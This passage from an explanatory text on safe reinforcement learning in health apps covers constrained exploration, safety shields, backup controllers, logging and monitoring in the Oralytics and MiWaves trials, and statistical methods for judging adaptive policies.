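A common method subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward. The penalty increases while harm is above the limit and decreases while harm is below it. It adjusts until the average number of falls meets the limit, unlike the penalty in the earlier reminder example, which was fixed at 50 points per fall.

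A system that keeps average harm within a limit can still be unfair to individuals. Suppose the limit is two falls per 1,000 patient-weeks. A cautious policy gets 80% of doses taken on time with one fall per 1,000 patient-weeks, and an aggressive policy gets 90% with five. If these are the only choices, the best permitted solution is to use the aggressive policy a quarter of the time. This gets 82.5% of doses taken on time and averages exactly two falls, but patients are five times as likely to fall in the weeks when they get the aggressive policy.

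The limit usually applies to the finished policy, so the system may exceed it while learning. It learns that a policy causes falls only after people fall. If it tries the aggressive policy for 200 patient-weeks, there is a 37% chance that nobody falls, and the system will then lower the penalty for harm instead of raising it. Constrained learning is therefore safer in a simulator than on live users, unless another mechanism blocks the dangerous actions.

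### Shields and backup controllers

A *shield* checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any forbidden action with a permitted one. A simple filter considers only the current state, whereas a shield can use a model to check whether the system could still stay safe after the action.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the shield checks once a second, the car can keep its speed only when the road ahead is clear for at least 60 metres, which allows 20 metres of travel before the next check and 40 for braking. At 70 metres from an obstacle, the shield lets the car continue. One second later 50 metres remain, so the shield overrides the policy and brakes, and the car stops 10 metres short of the obstacle.

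If the model is correct and the shield works, the car does not hit the obstacle, whatever the policy has learned. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop, so a shield that intervenes at 50 metres is too late. A developer can always assume a wet road, but a very cautious shield may prevent the car from ever joining busy traffic.

A shield also affects learning, so the log has to record the action the car actually took. If the policy proposed "keep going" and the shield braked, but the log pairs "keep going" with the safe outcome, the policy will learn that driving towards obstacles works well. Frequent overrides are also a warning, because they mean that the policy is safe only because of the shield.

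In the Simplex architecture, a verified backup controller takes over completely from the learned controller until the danger has passed. The learned controller may run only while the system is in a region from which the backup, a simpler controller, is certain to recover. Engineers prove or thoroughly test that the backup can do this, which is much easier than doing the same for a neural network that changes every week. The proof remains valid when the learned controller updates, as long as the machine and its surroundings still match the proof's assumptions.

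A backup controller offers little protection if it takes over outside the region where it is safe, so choosing when to switch to it is the hard part. Suppose an insulin pump must keep blood glucose above 70 milligrams per decilitre, and its backup simply stops the insulin. Insulin already in the body will lower glucose by another 50 points, so if the switch happens at 80, glucose will fall to 30. The backup has to take over before glucose falls to 120, and earlier still if the sensor reads high.

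Physical systems suit this approach because engineers can often calculate a braking distance or the remaining effect of a drug. It is less clear what a verified backup would be for an app that treats depression. Sending no message avoids a harmful message but may leave somebody alone in a crisis. Handing the case to a clinician is safer, if a clinician is available. (A backup that takes over because a sensor or server has failed raises separate problems, which belong with monitoring.)

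### What SAFE_DTx tested

*SAFE_DTx* (Rim, 2026) proposes combining several of these limits in health apps. One module predicts how the patient will respond to each possible action and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A second module removes every action that breaks a rule written by medical experts, then picks the best remaining action. When the prediction is too uncertain, the app uses the lowest-risk standard treatment and alerts staff. If a patient reports suicidal thoughts, the only action the app may take is to call for human help.

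Rim evaluated the framework by simulating 100 people with depression for 56 days, with no real patients. The evaluation compared the framework with two simple alternatives, one that optimized for the best long-term result without safety rules and one that followed a fixed schedule.

| Strategy | Unsafe days | Engagement count | Engagement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE_DTx | 0 (0%) | 1,146 | 88.8% |
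| No safety rules | 2,895 (51.7%) | 2,098 | 41.1% |
| Fixed schedule | 1,227 (21.9%) | 2,034 | 72.6% |

The article describes the fixed schedule as safe, but its results classify more than a fifth of that group's days as unsafe. Its claim of greater total engagement with SAFE_DTx is also doubtful. Engagement meant completing the day's session, and the counts suggest that the SAFE_DTx group completed about half as many sessions as either of the other groups. Dividing the engagement counts by the engagement rates implies that SAFE_DTx offered about 1,290 sessions in 5,600 patient-days, compared with about 2,800 under the fixed schedule. Some of the system's safety may have come from offering less treatment.

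Another reason the zero is weak evidence is that the simulator contained only the harms its designer put in, and the rules addressed those. Rim says that the results are illustrative and that there is no mathematical guarantee of safety. He proposes testing the framework next on past records, then with clinicians reviewing each recommendation, and only then in a randomised trial.

Wei and colleagues report that engineers have used safe optimisation on real machines, including quadrotor drones, robot arms and four-legged robots. Tests on people are at a much earlier stage. The 2018 experiment with one patient remains more direct evidence than SAFE_DTx, and the 2026 physical-activity design has not yet been deployed.

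### When is it acceptable to explore on users?

A limit can make exploration less dangerous, but users are still in an experiment, and some will get a worse action so that the system can learn. Rim reports that many researchers think health systems should learn from existing data or simulations instead of by trial and error on patients. That is a sensible starting point, but past data cannot show what an untried action does. Refusing to explore also harms people if the baseline is poor, because they keep receiving it.

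Consent is easiest to obtain in a trial such as Oralytics, where people enrol and an ethics board reviews the plan. Participants should know that the system selects actions partly at random, that its policy will change, and that other people's responses will affect what they receive. Nobody can describe next month's policy in advance, so participants have to consent to the range of permitted actions. This is another reason to keep that range small and easy to explain.

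Ordinary services often rely on their terms of use for consent, though few people read them. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of about 690,000 users to test whether emotions spread online. The journal that published the results in 2014 later printed an expression of concern that the study may not have followed the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out. A general notice is probably enough for a change in a button's colour. If the action could affect someone's health, the service should ask them directly, and people who refuse should still get the baseline service.

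Users' consent cannot justify exploration that endangers bystanders, who can't be asked. For example, a passenger may agree to ride in a car that experiments with its following distance, but the cyclist beside it has not. The limits on exploration therefore have to be strict enough to protect people who have not consented.

The second condition is that informed professionals are uncertain which option is better, a state medical ethicists call *equipoise*. A newly installed algorithm has no data on whether a blood thinner suits a patient with a bleeding ulcer, but doctors know that it doesn't, so the algorithm should not try it. Professionals may also be uncertain about the average patient but sure about a particular one, so a clinician should be able to remove an option for an individual patient.

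As results come in, it becomes clearer which treatment is better, but if each treatment keeps a fixed minimum probability of being assigned, some patients will still get the worse one. This was acceptable in Oralytics because a badly timed prompt does little harm. In a trial of a risky treatment, somebody has to be able to stop the randomisation.

Who bears the risk also matters. The first people to use a learning system get the policy based on the least data, while later users benefit from what the system learned from them. Members of small groups can also face more risk if the system learns about each group separately. Suppose it needs to test a new action on 500 different people in every group. That is one person in twenty in a group of 10,000 patients, but one in two in a group of 1,000. Excluding the small group would spare its members the tests but leave them with a policy designed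 for other people. A shared model reduces the number of tests, provided that the action works similarly in both groups. Whether or not the groups share a model, it helps to cap the number of experimental actions per person and to provide care for anyone the experiment injures.

Live exploration seems easiest to defend when a competent professional could reasonably have chosen any of the permitted actions for the user, and when the worst likely harm is minor and reversible. Reminder times and message wordings often meet this standard. Drug doses sometimes do, within a narrow range and under a clinician's supervision. When the possible harm is serious or permanent, a formal trial with independent oversight is a better place to learn than a live service.

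## Monitoring the running system and falling back when it fails

Limits on exploration protect users only while the software that applies them is running and has the right data. But servers crash, sensors stop sending data and programs lose the record of who is enrolled. Monitoring has to catch these failures quickly so that a *fallback* can take over until somebody repairs them. A fallback is a procedure fixed in advance.

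### What to record at each decision

If a patient gets a bad recommendation, engineers may have to work out why weeks later, after the policy has changed several times. For that they need a record of each decision:

- the context, meaning the information about the user exactly as the software had it at the time
- the action, and whether it reached the user
- the logged probability
- the response, and when it arrived
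- the version of the policy and of the surrounding code
- the *random seed*, a number that fixes the outcome of the random draw

An engineer can use the probability and the seed to repeat the draw and check that the system followed its policy. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, Oralytics stored a seed between 0 and 999 with every decision.

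Keeping the original context is difficult because data often arrive late. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, describe a deployment of the HeartSteps activity app in which recent step counts had not arrived when the system had to decide. The software used estimates instead but did not log them, and the real counts later overwrote them, so researchers could no longer reconstruct the decisions. Oralytics avoided this by storing both the brushing average it had used and the true one.

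The best way to test a log is to recalculate the model from the stored data and compare the result with the live version. The teams behind Oralytics and MiWaves, an app that aims to help young adults cut down on cannabis, did this after each update.

### How logs go wrong

The team that built Microsoft's Decision Service, the system behind the MSN experiments, had seen many logging faults. Agarwal and colleagues reproduced five of these faults in the training portion of a day of MSN data. They then trained a policy on the damaged data and compared its estimated performance with its performance on later, undamaged data. With a correct log, the two figures agreed to within 5%.

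| Fault in the log | How far apart the two figures were |
|---|---|
| Another program had changed some users' browsing history after the decision | 1.2 times |
| Clicks on two popular articles arrived before the rest | 1.3 times |
| Users' demographic details were missing | 2.4 times |
| Editors' overrides appeared as the system's choices | 3.0 times |
| The chosen action appeared among the inputs | 8.7 times |

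The first fault happens when the log stores a pointer to a database entry instead of a copy of its contents. Suppose a clinic's system recommends a drug at 8 a.m., before a patient's kidney test is back. If the log only points to the patient's record, then once the result is added, it will look as though the system had it when it made the recommendation. The next policy will then learn from information that isn't available when the drug has to be chosen.

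The overrides came from MSN's editors, who sometimes lock a breaking story into the top position. If the system chose article A with a probability of 0.7 and the editors replaced it with B, a faulty log would record B with a probability of 0.7, although B was certain to appear. The same problem arises whenever a doctor overrules a hospital system. The log should record both the system's choice and the treatment the patient received. Developers can then exclude overruled decisions from training, but the remaining data will contain little evidence about the kinds of patients for whom doctors overrule the system.

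The Decision Service prevents most of these faults by logging each decision as it happens. The component that picks the action sends the context, the action and its probability to the log under a unique key. The response arrives later with the same key, and the software joins the two records.

### Reproducible runs and live comparison

The Decision Service can also repeat an entire live run offline. It derives each random draw from the decision's key and saves every policy with an identifier. It records the order in which the learning software processed the data, because messages can arrive out of sequence. If the rerun differs from the live run, engineers can start looking for the cause at the first difference.

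Agarwal and colleagues used reruns to find dropped data and to trace the cause of an MSN model's poor performance. Engineers had initialized the model from another that was trained on too narrow a range of data. This triggered a bug that made the model's range of predictions incompatible with the real rewards. Reruns let the team rule out its own components and find the bug in the learning library. However, a rerun cannot show whether a decision was wise, because it reproduces good and bad policies equally well.

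The service compares the live policy with a safe alternative, using inverse propensity scoring to keep a running estimate of the reward the alternative would have received. A replay of MSN data tested three alternatives, which always showed the editors' first, second and third choices respectively. New estimates appeared within about 10 seconds on average. They swung widely at first. The learned policy moved ahead of the editors' first choice after 65,000 interactions, or about a minute at 1,000 requests per second, and finished the day 42% ahead.

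When the learned policy falls behind, the software could raise an alarm or automatically restore an earlier policy. Several customers planned such alarms, but none had them in production when Agarwal and colleagues wrote. The method suits a news site much better than a small health service. Oralytics made about 11,000 decisions in ten months, so it would never have reached 65,000. And if the log lists prompts that phones never received, the comparison will be wrong for every policy. A health app therefore needs simpler checks that work on a few events.

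### Severity levels and fallbacks

Trella and colleagues, writing in May 2026, sort problems into three levels:

- *Red* problems spoil participants' experience or the usefulness of the data, and need repair at once. Examples are far too many prompts, or a database that stops saving.
- *Yellow* problems stop the system from learning, or from choosing actions with its latest policy. An email goes out immediately, but the team has longer to respond.
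- *Green* problems need documenting so that analysts can allow for them later. A crash that engineers repaired without writing down the details stays green until they do.

A fallback can turn some red problems into yellow ones. For example, an algorithm crash that would be red because participants get nothing is yellow if a simpler procedure keeps sending prompts. But a fallback cannot recover data that nobody saved, and a check on the number of prompts per week may not find an excess until the week is over.

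One kind of fallback selects an action when the system cannot do so normally. Every morning, Oralytics prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of the trial for each participant's phone to download. For the current day, it applied the latest policy to the latest data. For the next two weeks, it applied the policy to the last known brushing average and assumed the participant had not opened the app. For later days, it gave each decision a 50% chance of a prompt. If the phone could not get a new schedule, it followed the last one it had. If the software could not build a schedule properly, it gave every decision a 50% chance of a prompt. MiWaves had no stored schedule, so its *backend controller*, the program that coordinates the other parts, made the 50% draw itself when the algorithm failed.

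The other kind covers updating. Oralytics left faulty data out of its updates, and MiWaves kept using its previous policy when an update failed.

A coin toss is a reasonable fallback when both options are harmless, but for a drug dose the system should fall back on the clinician's standard treatment. A stored schedule can also become outdated, since a phone that has been offline for a week won't have received a doctor's instruction from yesterday to stop the drug. The system has to log each fallback action with the correct probability of selecting it, or later estimates will attribute the fallback's decisions to the learned policy.

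### What went wrong in the two trials

MiWaves was larger and shorter than Oralytics, with 122 participants for 30 days each, from March to May 2024. The Oralytics team had little time to build its monitoring, so it used broad checks, automatic emails and a dashboard that staff read every day. The MiWaves team learned from this and wrote much more specific checks, which took more work beforehand but made faults quicker to diagnose.

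| Incident | What detected it | What the fallback did | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oralytics:** some phones got blank schedules | Staff reading the dashboard | Apparently nothing | Next business day |
| **Oralytics:** the algorithm crashed, twice | Monitoring system | Phones used their stored schedules | Running again the next day |
| **Oralytics:** the algorithm lost its database, three times | Monitoring system | Affected participants got 50% schedules | Team restarted the database and watched it for a week |
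| **Oralytics:** app-use data were missing or malformed, for two participants | Automatic check on incoming data | Kept the affected data out of updates | Teams changed how the software requested data and corrected the format |
| **MiWaves:** a participant got another's intervention | Monitoring system | Apparently nothing | Within one day |
| **MiWaves:** the server ran out of memory, twice | Monitoring system | Could help only while the controller was running | Team added memory and an alarm |
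| **MiWaves:** travel across time zones left gaps in the data | Empty or duplicate records before an update | Kept the affected decisions out of updates | Left until after the trial, as it affected under 3% of decisions |
| **MiWaves:** the algorithm had the wrong time of day for some participants | Followed from the empty records | Apparently nothing | Within two business days |

The blank schedules came from the controller, which did not wait long enough for the algorithm to prepare everyone's prompts. Trella and colleagues report that the algorithm was working properly. The phones' stored schedules probably didn't help because the phones had received a new, empty schedule. A rule that rejects empty schedules would have kept the old one in use.

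On the first day of MiWaves, participant A received the action meant for participant B because staff had removed fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm's list. The algorithm was still producing valid-looking output, so a fallback designed for crashes would not have taken over. If each action carries the participant's identifier, the phone can reject any meant for someone else.

Trella and colleagues grade the blank schedules green and the mix-up yellow. Both grades seem too low, since participants missed prompts in the first case and got the wrong intervention in the second. These errors did little harm when the messages were toothbrushing reminders and advice about cannabis. A developer who uses the scheme for a medicines app should grade each problem by the worst harm it could do to a patient, whichever component caused it.

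The memory failures exposed a weakness in the fallback. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the MiWaves algorithm and controller shared one machine, so a shortage of memory could bring down both. When the controller failed, so did the program that was supposed to make the 50% draw. The team added memory and an alarm for high memory use, which went off once more during the trial. Ghosh and colleagues recommend isolating each component with its own share of memory. It also helps to put the alarm on a separate machine that checks for a signal every few minutes, because software can't send an alert after it crashes.

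One of the crashes happened during a daily update. The software had not marked the update as complete, so after restarting it went back to the previous policy, and the update succeeded the next day. Loading the half-finished policy instead could have affected every participant.

Oralytics also suffered a larger loss. Trella and colleagues found that an engineering fault had incorrectly saved the data of 7 of the 79 participants (9 per cent), which left 72 for analysis. No fallback could recover the lost data. Rerunning each participant's first few days from the log takes little effort and can catch this kind of fault early.

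The alarms for too many or too few prompts never found a problem in either trial, which is a little odd for MiWaves. Its alarm was meant to go off when a participant was assigned prompts at more than 80% or fewer than 20% of the decisions in seven days. If each of the 14 decisions has a 50% chance of a prompt, that happens by chance in 1.3% of weeks. With 122 participants and about four weeks each, the alarm should have gone off around six times. Perhaps the check worked differently from its description, or staff disregarded alarms that chance could explain. Developers can avoid this doubt by calculating how often an alarm should go off by chance and testing before launch that false data triggers it.

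### Failures that the scheme leaves out

Most of these incidents were failures of the software around the learning algorithm: a short timeout, an outdated list of participants, a full memory. This doesn't show that the learning itself is safe, because Trella and colleagues define a learning failure as a technical fault, such as malformed data. They explicitly exclude bad initial settings and *distribution shift*, a change in the users or in how they respond, so a system could learn the wrong thing for weeks without triggering an alarm.

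The MSN policy that became outdated within two days, for example, had no technical fault. Developers can look for a shift in the inputs by comparing characteristics of this month's users, such as age or working pattern, with those of users in the original tests. This comparison misses cases where the same people start to respond differently, perhaps because they have grown tired of the reminders, so developers should also compare the model's predictions with what happens next. If the model predicts that 70% of 400 doses will be on time and only 62% are, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The team should first check that the sensors are working, because lost records can produce the same gap.

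Bad initial settings do the most damage when developers are too confident in them. Suppose developers believe that a prompt adds 5 seconds of brushing, but it shortens brushing by 5 seconds. Brushing times vary with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, and half the decisions lead to a prompt. If the developers enter their belief with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the model takes about 580 decisions to stop favouring prompts. If they enter it with a standard deviation of 1 second, it takes about 14,400, more than Oralytics made in its trial. Developers can easily become overconfident when the early data come from somewhat different conditions. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* notes that the earlier study behind Oralytics used older versions of both the toothbrush and the app.

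A developer can run a second copy of the model that starts from neutral assumptions and learns from the same log as the live model, but doesn't choose anything for users. If the two copies still recommend opposite actions after several weeks, the live policy depends more on its starting assumptions than on user feedback.

Another warning sign is a policy that stays at or near its probability limits. Oralytics and MiWaves both kept the probability of sending a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, and MiWaves had an alarm for values outside that range. Such an alarm catches a software error, but it does not go off if the policy gives everyone a probability close to 0.8 for a month.

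### A monitoring table for a reminder app

The table below applies these lessons to the hypothetical app that reminds people to take blood-pressure tablets and updates its policy every Sunday. Its fallback is a reminder at a fixed time, which the pharmacist chooses and the phone stores. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real team would set its own from its pilot data.

| Alarm | Threshold | Owner | Response |
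|---|---|---|---|
| Possible double dose, or a fall after a reminder | One report | Duty pharmacist | Suspend the patient's reminders and call the same day |
| Action carries another patient's identifier | One case | Engineer on call | Phone rejects it and uses the fixed time; stop learned reminders for everyone until the lists match |
| Reminders do not reach phones | Under 95% confirmed within 15 minutes | Engineer on call | Phones use the fixed time |
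| Phone out of contact | Three days | Pharmacy staff | Replace stored reminders with a request to call the pharmacy, in case the prescription has changed |
| Fallback in use | Over 5% of a day's decisions | Engineer on call | Find the cause, even if no patient has complained |
| Server memory | Over 80% full | Engineer on call | Add memory before anything crashes |
| Bottle-sensor data missing | Over 10%, or a gap of 5 percentage points between patient groups | Data engineer | Postpone Sunday's update |
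| Rerun differs from the live update | Any difference | Data engineer | Keep the previous policy |
| On-time doses below the model's prediction | Three standard errors, overall or in any group | Statistician | Check the sensors, freeze updates and review the policy |
| Probabilities near a limit | Over half of a week's decisions | Statistician | Compare with the copy that started from neutral assumptions |

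Some of these thresholds detect problems more slowly in order to reduce false alarms. If the statistician checks ten patient groups every week, a threshold of three standard errors would produce less than one false alarm a year for low results, compared with about twelve at two standard errors. Staff who get a false alarm every month may stop reading them carefully. The thresholds in the first two rows have no such margin, because a single case could mean that a patient is in danger.

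Each owner also needs a deputy and working hours that match the risk. The Oralytics team repaired the blank schedules on the next business day, which was soon enough for a toothbrushing app. In an app that installs new policies on Sundays, a fault left until Monday will already have affected a full day of doses.

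## Deciding from accumulating data whether to continue, promote or withdraw a policy

Alarms show when the software has failed, but not whether the learned policy is better for users than the one it replaced. To judge that, the team has to compare results as they come in, then keep the policy at its current number of users, give it more, or withdraw it. The data are easy to misread, partly because people look at them many times before deciding, and partly because the system's own actions determine which data it collects.

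### Why repeated checking misleads

When two policies are equally good, a standard test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time, provided the analyst tests once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the analyst tests five times at even intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With ten tests it is about 19%, and with fifty, roughly a year of weekly checks, about 32%. The risk grows more slowly than the number of tests because each test reuses the earlier data, but it approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

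About half of these false alarms favour the new policy. If the new policy is no better than the old one, a team that checks weekly for a year and promotes it at the first good result therefore has about a 16% chance of promoting it.

Clinical trials usually plan a fixed number of looks at the data and require stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. With five looks, Pocock's method from 1977 requires significance at the 1.6% level each time. O'Brien and Fleming's method from 1979 requires a difference of 4.6 standard errors at the first look but only 2.04 at the last, so a trial stops early only for a very large effect. Both methods suit a study with a planned end, which a live service may not have.

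### Confidence sequences

A 95% *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has that chance of containing the true value only at a single sample size chosen beforehand. A team using a confidence sequence can therefore check the results every day, stop whenever it likes, or collect more data after an unclear result without invalidating the intervals.

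One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine betting against a claim, such as that a reminder succeeds half the time. The gambler starts with a stake of 1, which grows by half after each success and shrinks by half after each failure. If the claim is true, the game is fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. A stake of 20 is therefore good evidence that the reminder succeeds more than half the time. Eight successes in a row would raise the stake to about 26. The analyst tests every other possible success rate in the same way, and the lowest rate for which the stake has not reached 20 is the lower end of the interval. Bets on failures give the upper end.

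Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals because they allow people to check the results at any time. The table compares an ordinary interval with a common type of confidence sequence, tuned to be tightest at about 2,000 users, for a reminder that succeeds about half the time.

| Users so far | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ± 4.4 percentage points | ± 7.3 |
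| 2,000 | ± 2.2 | ± 3.4 |
| 8,000 | ± 1.1 | ± 1.7 |

Even at its tightest, this sequence needs about 2.4 times as many users as a single planned look to reach the same precision. The extra users seem justified for a service that people will check anyway.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies the betting method to policies that are not yet in use. It weights the live system's results by inverse propensity scoring, and the live policy can keep learning while this happens. A team can therefore watch the estimate for a candidate policy and release the candidate once the interval shows that it beats the current policy, a practice called *gated deployment*. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) addresses how to find the best of several policies.

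As in other off-policy evaluation, the live system must log the probability of each action it chooses and sometimes try every action the candidate might take. This rules out algorithms that always choose the action with the highest plausible reward. Users and their responses may change over time, but the system's earlier actions must not cause the change. A reminder app that tires people out breaks this condition. The interval then describes how the candidate would do with people who have already received the live system's reminders. The candidate might do differently if it had sent the reminders from the start.

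The method also works when the probabilities are very unequal. In an example from Waudby-Smith and colleagues, most patients have a one-in-five chance of a new treatment, but a small high-risk group has only a one-in-a-thousand chance. Some earlier methods widen the interval to allow for the largest possible weight, here 1,000. With this method, the interval's width depends mainly on how much the weighted results actually vary. The narrower interval is valid for the average patient, but it is no reason for confidence about the high-risk group, because if that group had 2,000 members, only about two would have received the treatment.

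The betting intervals can also fail when a policy's performance changes. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, they stopped containing the true value after it changed abruptly at the thousandth decision. A second version of the method stays valid through such changes because it estimates the policy's average performance to date, but that average can hide a recent decline. If a policy succeeds 70% of the time for 40 weeks and 50% for the next ten, its average is 66%, still above a baseline of 60%. Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025) note in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* that responses in behaviour-change programmes typically do not stay stable, which makes apps of this kind especially prone to the problem. A team can start a fresh sequence of intervals every quarter. Using 98.75% confidence for each sequence instead of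 95% keeps the total risk of a false alarm over the year within 5%.

### Why averages from a learning system are biased

In a system that learns, the average results a team might use to compare actions tend to be too low. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a two-stage trial of two equally good treatments. Each treatment goes to half the people in the first stage, and the one that looks better goes to 90% of people in the second.

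Suppose each stage has 100 people and both treatments succeed 50% of the time. If treatment A gets lucky in the first stage and succeeds with 30 of 50 people, it goes to 90 more in the next stage, of whom about 45 succeed. Its final average is 75 out of 140, or 54%. If it succeeds with only 20 of the first 50, it goes to just ten more people and ends with about 25 out of 60, or 42%. The average of those two results is 48%, which is below the true rate of 50%. An action that starts poorly may look worse than it is because it gets too little new data to correct most of its bad luck, while a lucky start is followed by enough data to correct it.

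Inverse propensity scoring removes this bias but makes the estimate's precision depend on early luck. After an unlucky start, treatment A has a 10% chance of being assigned, so each later result from A counts ten times. The estimate is then far less precise than after a lucky start, and its errors no longer follow a bell curve. Hadad and colleagues start from a doubly robust estimate and give less weight to decisions where the treatment was unlikely. This restores the bell curve in large samples, but it introduces a small bias that fades as data accumulate. No weighting can help if the system almost stopped using a treatment early on.

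*Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) proves that, under several common algorithms, ordinary averages also fail to follow a bell curve when two actions work equally well. Since neither action is better, chance determines which one the system chooses more often, so the precision of the comparison varies from run to run. Standard tests can then report a difference too often when there is none.

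One method for comparing two actions suits a system that updates its policy weekly. Because the policy is fixed within each week, the analyst calculates the difference in average outcome between the actions for each week, divides it by its standard error, and combines the weekly results. If four weeks give 1.2, 0.4, 1.5 and 0.9, the combined result is their sum divided by the square root of four, or 2.0. If the system sends toothbrushing prompts, for example, the method still works when everyone brushes less in December, provided that the benefit of a prompt stays the same. The system must also keep trying both actions.

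A shared model adds a further complication because one participant's responses change what the others receive. If the first few people in a trial happen to respond well to prompts, everybody who joins later gets more prompts, so the results of 72 participants are not independent. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, show that the usual standard errors can be too small here and derive a larger, corrected version. The correction relies on having many users, but it allows for treatments that change how people respond later and does not require the learning system's own model to be right.

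These corrections are mainly for analysis at the end of a trial, so they do not make repeated checking safe. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021), which provides similar intervals for systems that adapt to each user's situation, warns that testing many hypotheses remains a risk. It adds that adaptive experiments must follow the same ethical guidelines as conventional ones.

### The ECMO trial and REMAP-CAP

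A trial in newborns shows what happens when a system learns too quickly. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a machine outside the body to add oxygen to the blood of babies whose lungs are failing. In 1985 Bartlett and colleagues published a trial comparing it with conventional treatment. They wanted as few babies as possible to get the worse treatment, so they assigned treatments by drawing from an imaginary urn that began with one ball for each. After each outcome, they added a ball for that baby's treatment if the baby survived, or for the other treatment if the baby died.

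The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died. That left three balls for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, and the next ten babies all received ECMO and survived. In total, all 11 babies on ECMO survived and the only control patient died.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because we can learn very little about conventional treatment from one death. At 95% confidence, that death is compatible with any survival rate up to 95%, and the 11 survivors are compatible with an ECMO survival rate as low as 76%. The babies who received ECMO may also have been less ill than the one who didn't.

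Many doctors remained unconvinced, and other trials followed. The largest, in the UK, randomised 185 babies in the 1990s. In that trial, 54 of the 92 babies assigned to conventional care died, compared with 30 of the 93 assigned to ECMO. The Michigan trial had favoured the right treatment but produced too little evidence to settle the matter, so later trials had to assign many more babies to the treatment that turned out to be worse. The same problem can arise if a live system almost stops using the baseline after a few good weeks.

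REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe pneumonia and COVID-19, adapts more cautiously. It can assign more patients to treatments that seem to be working, but it updates the assignment probabilities at scheduled analyses instead of after each patient. Its investigators declare a treatment effective when the estimated probability that it is better than the control exceeds 99%.

In 2021 the trial reported results for two arthritis drugs in critically ill COVID-19 patients. In the control group, 142 of 397 patients died in hospital (36%), compared with 98 of 350 assigned tocilizumab (28%) and 10 of 45 assigned sarilumab (22%). Both drugs passed the threshold. The sarilumab group was small, so its true death rate could plausibly have been from about 10% to 34%, but the control group was large enough to estimate the death rate without either drug fairly precisely.

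### What zero harmful events can rule out

A policy with good average results may still occasionally cause serious harm. When no such harm has been observed, the release checklist divides 3 by the number of uses to get an upper limit on its rate. With no events among 3,000 users, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the team needs 30,000 users without an event.

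A policy that changes every week is harder to assess. If each version serves 300 different users, a week without harm supports an upper limit of only 1 in 100 on that version's harm rate. After ten such weeks, the 3,000 users support a limit of 1 in 1,000, but only on the average rate across the ten versions. If nine versions were harmless and the tenth injured 1 in 100 users, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no injuries. The limit for the worst version is therefore still 1 in 100, and the data include no users of next week's version.

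Pooling is easier to justify for an action than for a policy. Suppose the ten versions all chose between a low and a high dose of the same drug, and 900 of the 3,000 patients received the high dose. If nobody came to harm, the upper limit on the high dose's rate of harm is 1 in 300. That limit also applies to a new version that gives everyone the high dose, but the limit of 1 in 1,000 calculated from all 3,000 patients does not. If the earlier versions gave the high dose only to people under 60, there is no evidence about its safety for older patients.

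A team can reasonably pool evidence about an action when:

- the action itself has not changed, and neither have the limits on how often the system may use it
- earlier versions used it on the same kinds of people, in numbers large enough to support the claim for each kind
- staff looked for the harm in the same way throughout, and for long enough to see it
- the harm does not build up over repeated use, or the team has followed people through as many uses as the new version will make
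- specialists know of no reason why the new version's combinations of actions would be more dangerous

The fourth condition is easy to miss. If each person used an app for only one week, ten weeks of data do not show how the app affects someone over ten weeks.

### Telling personalisation from noise

A learning system is harder to assure than a fixed rule, so it should at least do something a fixed rule cannot. Chance can produce the patterns in charts that developers often cite, where the system seems to have learned what suits each person. This can happen because the system acts on its early estimates, and those actions then affect the data it collects.

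*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this and applies it to the HeartSteps activity app. The app decided five times a day whether to suggest some activity, and it learned separately for each of 91 users. The researchers analysed up to 90 days per person and had enough data for 63 people. They marked a user as potentially personalised if the model favoured the same choice at least 90% of the time, and 18 of the 63 met this criterion.

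The researchers then simulated the trial 500 times with the real algorithm, using each person's own data but removing any benefit from the suggestions. Any apparent personalisation in these simulations therefore had to come from chance. In about 20% of them, the count was more extreme than the real count of 18, so the real count is weak evidence of personalisation.

The details are more favourable to the app. For 17 of the 18 users the model favoured sending suggestions, and no simulated trial produced that many. When the researchers tested the 18 individually, 13 had patterns that chance was unlikely to explain. However, a rule that always sends a suggestion would serve those 17 people just as well. Better evidence of personalisation comes from the situations that changed the model's forecasts:

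| Feature | Users whose forecasts seemed to depend on it | Compared with simulations in which it had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| How much the person's activity at that hour varied | 39 of 60 | More than in any simulation |
| Whether the person was away from home and work | 7 of 12 | More than in any simulation |
| Recent use of the app | 4 of 43 | Fewer than in the simulations |

The team had expected app use to matter, and this result is a reason to redefine or drop that input. Ghosh and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. It assumes that the algorithm's model of the reward is correct. It also treats the users as fixed, so it cannot show that other users would respond the same way.

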